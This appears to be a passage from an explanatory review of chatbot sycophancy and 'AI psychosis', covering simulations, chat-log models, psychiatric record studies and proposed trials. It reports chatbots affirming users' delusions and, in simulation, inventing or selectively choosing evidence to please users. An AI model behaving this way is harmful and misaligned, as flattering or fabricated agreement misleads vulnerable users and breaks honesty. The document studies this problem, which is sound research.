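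People don't always recognize that a chatbot is being sycophantic, or act on it when they do. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe after weeks of talking with a chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2026) reports that Torres and another user, Allan Brooks, both eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral into delusion.

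### Simulated spirals

Chandra and colleagues simulated the loop with the same probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. A simulated user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one, such as that vaccines are safe and that they are dangerous. In each round, the user voices one of the two views, with a probability equal to their current confidence in it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

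An impartial reply reports one of the two pieces of evidence at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the view the user has just voiced, and invents it if necessary. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100 percent and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became 99 percent confident in the false claim. A user who trusts the chatbot reaches that point after only 12 more replies in favour of the false claim than against it, since each extra reply multiplies the odds by 1.5, the odds need to reach 99, and 1.5¹² ≈ 130.

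Trusting users almost never spiralled into false certainty with an impartial chatbot. The rate was significantly higher when just 10 percent of replies were sycophantic, and reached 50 percent when all of them were. The other half became certain of the truth, because a sycophantic chatbot reinforces whichever view the user starts to favour. A chatbot that invented evidence at random caused fewer spirals than one that invented it to please the user. Both gave false information, but only the sycophantic one responded to the user's opinion, so the comparison isolates the effect of this feedback.

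The researchers also tested two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence reduced spirals but did not eliminate them, because it could still select facts that suited the user. Telling users that the chatbot might be sycophantic reduced them much further. Informed users were still more likely to spiral than with an impartial chatbot when 10 to 50 percent of replies were sycophantic, but above 50 percent they soon recognised the pattern. A chatbot that selected true facts misled informed users more than one that invented evidence, probably because selection is harder to detect.

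The title's claim that even ideal reasoners spiral holds in the simulation, with some qualification. The trusting user reasons perfectly, but from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. Informed users start from correct assumptions about how the chatbot works and consider every level of sycophancy equally likely. When they are 99 percent confident, they must be right at least 99 percent of the time on average, so no more than about 1 percent of them, averaged over all levels of sycophancy, can ever spiral. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a very small increase in risk can affect many people when a chatbot has a billion users.

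The simulation's outcome also depends on what the user believes at the start. A simulated user who is undecided about vaccines voices the false view half the time, which gives the chatbot many chances to support it. One who sees a one-in-a-million chance that they have supernatural powers would almost never mention the idea, and the chatbot would reinforce their disbelief. Real users, however, also bring up ideas they don't believe, out of curiosity or for fun. One person in the logs that Moore and colleagues analysed began by having the chatbot write fiction and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character.

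If the user instead raises the idea every time, as in the worked example, even a belief that starts at a probability of one in a million would pass 99 percent after 46 agreeable replies. Most people could probably hear 46 times that they have supernatural powers without becoming convinced, so they probably don't give each reply the same weight. The quiz takers studied by Liu and colleagues came to trust the AI less over time, and in Hassan and Barber's experiments each further repetition of a statement added less belief. A chatbot's tenth affirmation is also weak new evidence, because the model produced it from a context that contained the previous nine.

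Other simplifications would make the simulation understate the risk of spirals. The chatbot's share of sycophantic replies stays the same for all 100 rounds, and the users have no strong wish for the idea to be true. However, the users also never sleep, forget, or talk to a sceptical friend, all of which would tend to slow a spiral. The simulation shows that sycophancy is enough to produce spirals under its assumptions, but its rates don't estimate how many real users are at risk.

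### Estimating the loop from chat logs

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for mutual influence between user and chatbot in the 19 chat logs that Moore and colleagues had analysed. They used the labels for whether each message endorsed a delusion to fit a statistical model in which every delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades from turn to turn. The model fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot echoed the user but did not influence the user in return.

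The table gives the half-life of each kind of influence, the number of turns it takes to fall by half. The last column shows how much the average accumulated influence multiplies the odds that the next message endorses a delusion.

| Influence | Half-life | Multiplier on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 turns | 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 turns | 1.5 |
| User's earlier messages on user | 2.40 turns | 1.5 |
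| Chatbot's earlier messages on chatbot | 2.52 turns | 3.0 |

A delusional message from the user had by far the strongest immediate effect, but the effect faded almost at once. Delusional content persisted mostly because the chatbot stayed consistent with its own earlier replies, probably because those replies remained in its context. This suggests that a chatbot with no record of the conversation may be better placed to interrupt a spiral. Brooks's belief collapsed after he took it to Gemini, which had no record of the three weeks in which another chatbot had agreed with him.

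These short half-lives don't easily explain beliefs that last for months. In this model, less than 2 percent of a single chatbot message's influence on the user remains after five turns, so the chatbot can sustain its influence only by repeatedly endorsing delusions. It did so in 28.6 percent of its messages in these logs. However, the labels record only what people wrote and don't measure how firmly they believed it, so a user who spends ten messages asking about dinner may be just as deluded as before.

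The order of messages is also limited evidence that one side influenced the other. While a conversation is about faster-than-light travel, both sides will tend to produce messages that count as delusional, and when the subject changes, both will tend to stop. In the statistical model, this shared topic could appear as mutual influence, or as the chatbot's consistency with itself. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured factors could affect their estimates. They also modelled only endorsements, so the results can't show what would have happened if the chatbot had objected. Objecting might not have helped, since directly contradicting a delusion is often ineffective.

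## Whether heavy use is a cause or a sign of the crisis

People in crisis cases used chatbots far more than most users do, and some of them came to severe harm. There may be a dose-response effect, in which more conversation makes a crisis more likely, but a person who is becoming ill may also talk to a chatbot all night because of the illness. The total number of messages would look the same either way.

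### Three explanations

Long exposure might cause the harm, for instance through a feedback loop in which a chatbot keeps affirming a user's idea. Or an emerging illness might cause the heavy use. The Australian Psychological Society, quoting a health information service, lists grandiose ideas, increased energy and a reduced need for sleep among the symptoms of mania. Someone with these symptoms has more to say and spends more hours awake. Isolation could also lead to heavy use, since a lonely person has fewer alternatives. Heavy use and illness could also worsen each other, if lost sleep leads to longer conversations and these further reduce sleep.

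| Explanation | Expected order of events | Expected result if someone else limits the use |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure causes the harm | Use rises while the person is well, and symptoms follow | Fewer or milder crises |
| Illness or isolation causes the use | Symptoms come first and also show up elsewhere, such as in spending or phone calls | Less chatting, but just as many crises |
| Each feeds the other | Either comes first, then both rise together | Slower or milder crises, though the original illness may remain |

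The order of events is hard to establish because psychotic illness often begins with months of mild symptoms that nobody recognises at the time. Heavy use that began before the diagnosis may still have begun after the illness did. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbot safety, describes risk building up over days or weeks and notes that compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people may precede a marked decline. This sequence doesn't establish whether heavy use is a cause or a sign of the crisis, because lost sleep can trigger mania and can also be an early symptom of it.

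Recovery after someone stops using a chatbot is ambiguous evidence about the cause too, because patients often lose access when they enter hospital, where they also receive medication and get some sleep.

### How illness can produce a false gradient

Epidemiologists take a dose-response gradient seriously when judging whether an association is causal. The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill included it in his 1965 list of considerations for that judgment, with the example that deaths from lung cancer rise with the number of cigarettes people smoke a day. A hidden difference between smokers and non-smokers could explain why smokers die of lung cancer more often, but to explain the gradient, that difference would also have to grow with the number of cigarettes smoked.

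This reasoning is less persuasive when the illness can increase the dose. People with worse headaches take more painkillers, so pain rises steadily with the number of pills even though the pills help. The loneliest people could likewise use a chatbot the most, even if it comforts them.

Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 users are entering a manic episode for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Half of them become heavy users, compared with 1 percent of everyone else.

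| Use | Entering a manic episode | Everyone else | Share entering an episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 200 | 89,100 | 0.2% |
| Moderate | 300 | 8,910 | 3.3% |
| Heavy | 500 | 990 | 33.6% |

In this example, heavy users are about 150 times as likely as light users to be entering an episode, even though the chatbot harms nobody. A link between heavier use and more episodes would be stronger evidence that use causes them if researchers had measured use well before the first symptoms, or had assigned the amount of use themselves.

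### Four weeks of ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI randomised how people used ChatGPT but not how long they spent on it. They asked participants to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 people completed the study. They randomly assigned each person to a mode (text, a professional-sounding voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice).

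People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier than lighter users, socialised less with other people, were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and reported more compulsive use. These comparisons account for participants' initial scores, which matters because initial loneliness very strongly predicted final loneliness.

Since people chose how long to talk, these links are correlations. Adjusting for initial loneliness doesn't account for events during the month, such as a break-up that makes someone lonelier and leaves them spending the evenings with ChatGPT. The adjustment is even weaker for dependence and compulsive use, because the researchers first measured these after a week of use.

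Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, so heavy users didn't necessarily become lonelier. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, and they acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the decline.

Random assignment did affect how long people talked. The expressive voice group averaged 6.16 minutes a day and the text group 4.35. But comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of time, because voice and text also differ in other ways.

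The voice groups also did better than the text group on loneliness and dependence among people with equal usage. But six minutes a day was typical in the expressive voice group and high for the text group, so this comparison matches typical voice users with unusually keen text users, which partly undoes the random assignment.

The doses were also small compared with those in crisis cases. The heaviest user averaged 27.65 minutes a day, which adds up to

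27.65 minutes × 28 days ≈ 774 minutes, or about 13 hours.

Allan Brooks averaged more than that in a single day.

### Who becomes a heavy user

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed the same trial together with data from the public ChatGPT service. People who socialised less at the start of the trial went on to use the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). The researchers measured socialising before the trial's chatbot use began, so that use can't have caused the difference. At least some of the link between heavy use and isolation therefore arises because less social people choose to use chatbots more.

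People who spent more time with the chatbot also tended to have a larger decline in socialising over the month (a correlation of −0.22). Initial isolation doesn't easily explain this decline, since people who socialised little at the start tended to socialise slightly more by the end. The remaining explanations are that the chatbot reduced socialising, or that changes in people's lives during the month affected both their chatbot use and their socialising. The correlation is modest, since time spent accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in how people's socialising changed (0.22 squared). Only 39 percent of the 2,539 people recruited finished the study, and those who dropped out may have responded differently.

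The public data contain a clearer example of selection. Phang and colleagues used software to look for emotional cues, such as a user expressing affection or seeking support, in 398,707 conversations from late 2024. Most cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. But when the researchers assigned voice or text at random in the trial, they found no clear evidence that voice made people emotional, and Fang and colleagues found the most emotional content in text conversations. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want an emotional connection choose voice. An association between heavy use and harm could shrink in the same way if researchers randomised the amount of use.

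Phang and colleagues also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. Most rarely had emotional conversations, but a small number showed a given emotional cue in more than half of their conversations. If heavy use steadily produced attachment, these cues should have become more common over time. Among users with at least 14 days of data, the cues stayed level or declined for most and increased for a minority.

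This is some evidence against a general build-up, but people entered the group on a day when they were among the 1,000 heaviest voice users, and behaviour tends to become more ordinary after an extreme day. Some may also have become attached before the tracking began. For the minority whose conversations grew more emotional, the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else in their lives caused this.

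More recent work has not settled whether heavy use or the crisis comes first. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, describes a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* that links extensive use to "addiction-like attachment" and worsening symptoms. That paper draws on existing research, so it is not a new test of cause and effect.

### What psychiatric records show

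Medical records can better show whether the crisis or the heavy use came first, because they may describe a patient's health before the chatbot use. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues in Denmark searched almost 11 million notes from September 2022 to June 2025 on 53,974 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings. The notes of 126 patients mentioned chatbots. Two of the researchers judged that 38 of these patients had notes compatible with harm. The largest groups were 11 patients with delusions, 6 with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and 5 with eating disorders. For 32 patients, the notes described apparently constructive uses, such as companionship or learning about their condition.

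All 53,974 people had been in contact with psychiatric services, so the study can't show how often chatbots harm people who were previously well. Privacy rules also prevented the researchers from describing the 38 patients' symptoms in detail, so readers can't check whether the illness or the chatbot use came first. The figure of 38 out of 53,974 isn't a rate of harm, because staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots. Mentions of chatbots increased over the period, but in Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. He also suspects that many cases went unrecorded.

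A later American study examined the chatbot's role more closely, using four categories that the psychiatrist John Torous and colleagues proposed in *The Lancet* (Harvard Gazette, 2026). A chatbot can be a catalyst that sets off new symptoms, an amplifier that worsens existing ones, a co-author that helps construct a delusion, or merely the object of one. Torous says what clinicians see in emergency departments and clinics "seems very different" from the press coverage.

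Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), they classified 28 patients, or 0.013 percent, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. They rated the chatbot as an amplifier in 64 percent of these cases, as the object of the delusion in 21 percent, and rarely as a catalyst. This best fits the third explanation, that a chatbot worsens an illness already under way. However, the researchers made these ratings from clinical notes, using an unvalidated scale.

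Of the 28 patients, 61 percent were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 29 percent of another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the preprint of the study, reports that first episodes were also significantly less common among 17 psychotic patients whose chatbot use was neutral. First-episode patients are often young, and young people use chatbots more. That could explain the first difference but probably not the second, because both of those groups used chatbots. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. If so, the illness leads people to use chatbots, which can then make it worse.

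Prior illness is less common in other samples. More than 60 percent of the members of the Human Line Project, the support community, reportedly had no history of mental illness. The difference from the Danish patients is unsurprising, since those patients were already in psychiatric care, while the project's members sought support for problems involving chatbots. Members with no history could also have had a first episode that began before their heavy use.

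Individual case reports, such as Aquilina's on the 13-year-old girl, point to several causes. Shah and Morrin considered the chatbot one of several interacting influences on their patient, whose psychosis was substance-induced, and not the primary cause. Published reports also seldom measure the dose. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review that tabulates published accounts, describes the exposure in one entry as repeated and prolonged but "not systematically quantified". That entry summarises an expert commentary, so the table has more entries than patients.

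### Why company estimates don't give a risk per hour

In October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* alongside estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis. Platformer reports that in a given week, 0.07 percent of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent expressed suicidal intent and another 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two.

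A risk per hour would require different numbers:

risk per hour = new crises caused by use ÷ total hours of use.

OpenAI's estimates count everyone who shows signs of psychosis or mania in a particular week, including people who have been ill for years, and the same person can be counted again the following week. They don't show how long these users talked with ChatGPT or whether their symptoms began before they started using it. Some people in any population of 800 million would have psychosis or mania even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and OpenAI points out that mental ill-health exists in every society.

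Dividing users by hours of use wouldn't solve the problem, because people who write more give the detection software more chances to flag them. Suppose it wrongly flags one message in 100,000. Someone who sends 10 messages a week has a 0.01 percent chance of being wrongly flagged that week, while someone who sends 1,000 has a chance of about 1 percent. Heavy users would appear to be 100 times as likely to be in crisis even if no one were. Phang and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their own software, which labels a whole conversation as emotional if any one message is.

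### Studies that could separate cause from sign

Researchers can't ethically assign people to months of intense chatbot use, but they could randomly assign volunteers who are already heavy users to their usual access, a daily limit or a two-week break. They would compare the groups as assigned, check whether participants switched to another chatbot, and support anyone who found the separation distressing.

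Crises are rare, so a trial that counted them would have to be enormous. Suppose 0.07 percent of people with normal access showed signs of psychosis or mania in the final week, and a limit halved that share. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, each group would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0007 + 0.00035) ÷ (0.0007 − 0.00035)² ≈ 67,000 people.

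Probably only an AI company could run a trial of that size. A smaller trial could measure sleep, time with other people and confidence in unusual beliefs, all of which may change before a crisis. It could also test why limits work. For example, one group could use the chatbot for an hour during the day and another for an hour after midnight. A difference between the groups would suggest that lost sleep matters independently of the amount of conversation.

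Changes to the chatbots offer another test. If heavy use is only a symptom, making the replies less sycophantic should not change the number of crises. In the Vanderbilt study, 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, or about one a month, compared with one every four months before. The increase is consistent with a more sycophantic model doing more harm, but chatbot use was also growing rapidly, and clinicians were probably becoming more alert to it.

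Later changes went in the opposite direction. OpenAI said that its October 2025 update reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent, and in 2026 it described further changes to help ChatGPT recognise danger that becomes clear only over time. Transluce, a research organisation, tested 77 versions of AI models and found in August 2026 that newer ones respond much better to users in obvious crisis. But its simulated conversations averaged only about 20 messages, so they are limited evidence of how models behave in very long ones.

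Researchers could use such a change as a test by comparing hospital admissions before and after it, both among users of the updated chatbot and among users of one that stayed the same. Counting warning signs in the chats would be less reliable, because a user may stop mentioning a delusion once the chatbot starts to challenge it.

Chat logs could help establish the order of events. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a plan by researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford to study patients' chat logs alongside their psychiatric histories and treatment records. Message times could show whether a patient was already awake every night before the first delusional message, and the records might show whether symptoms had started earlier still.

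A study of patients alone would still leave out heavy users who came to no harm. Matching each patient with healthy users who sent just as many messages could reveal differences in sleep, topics or the chatbot's replies, but not the effect of the number of messages, which would be the same in both groups. To estimate the effect of dose, researchers would have to draw the comparison group from all users, regardless of how much they chatted, and measure everyone's use before the patients' first symptoms appeared.
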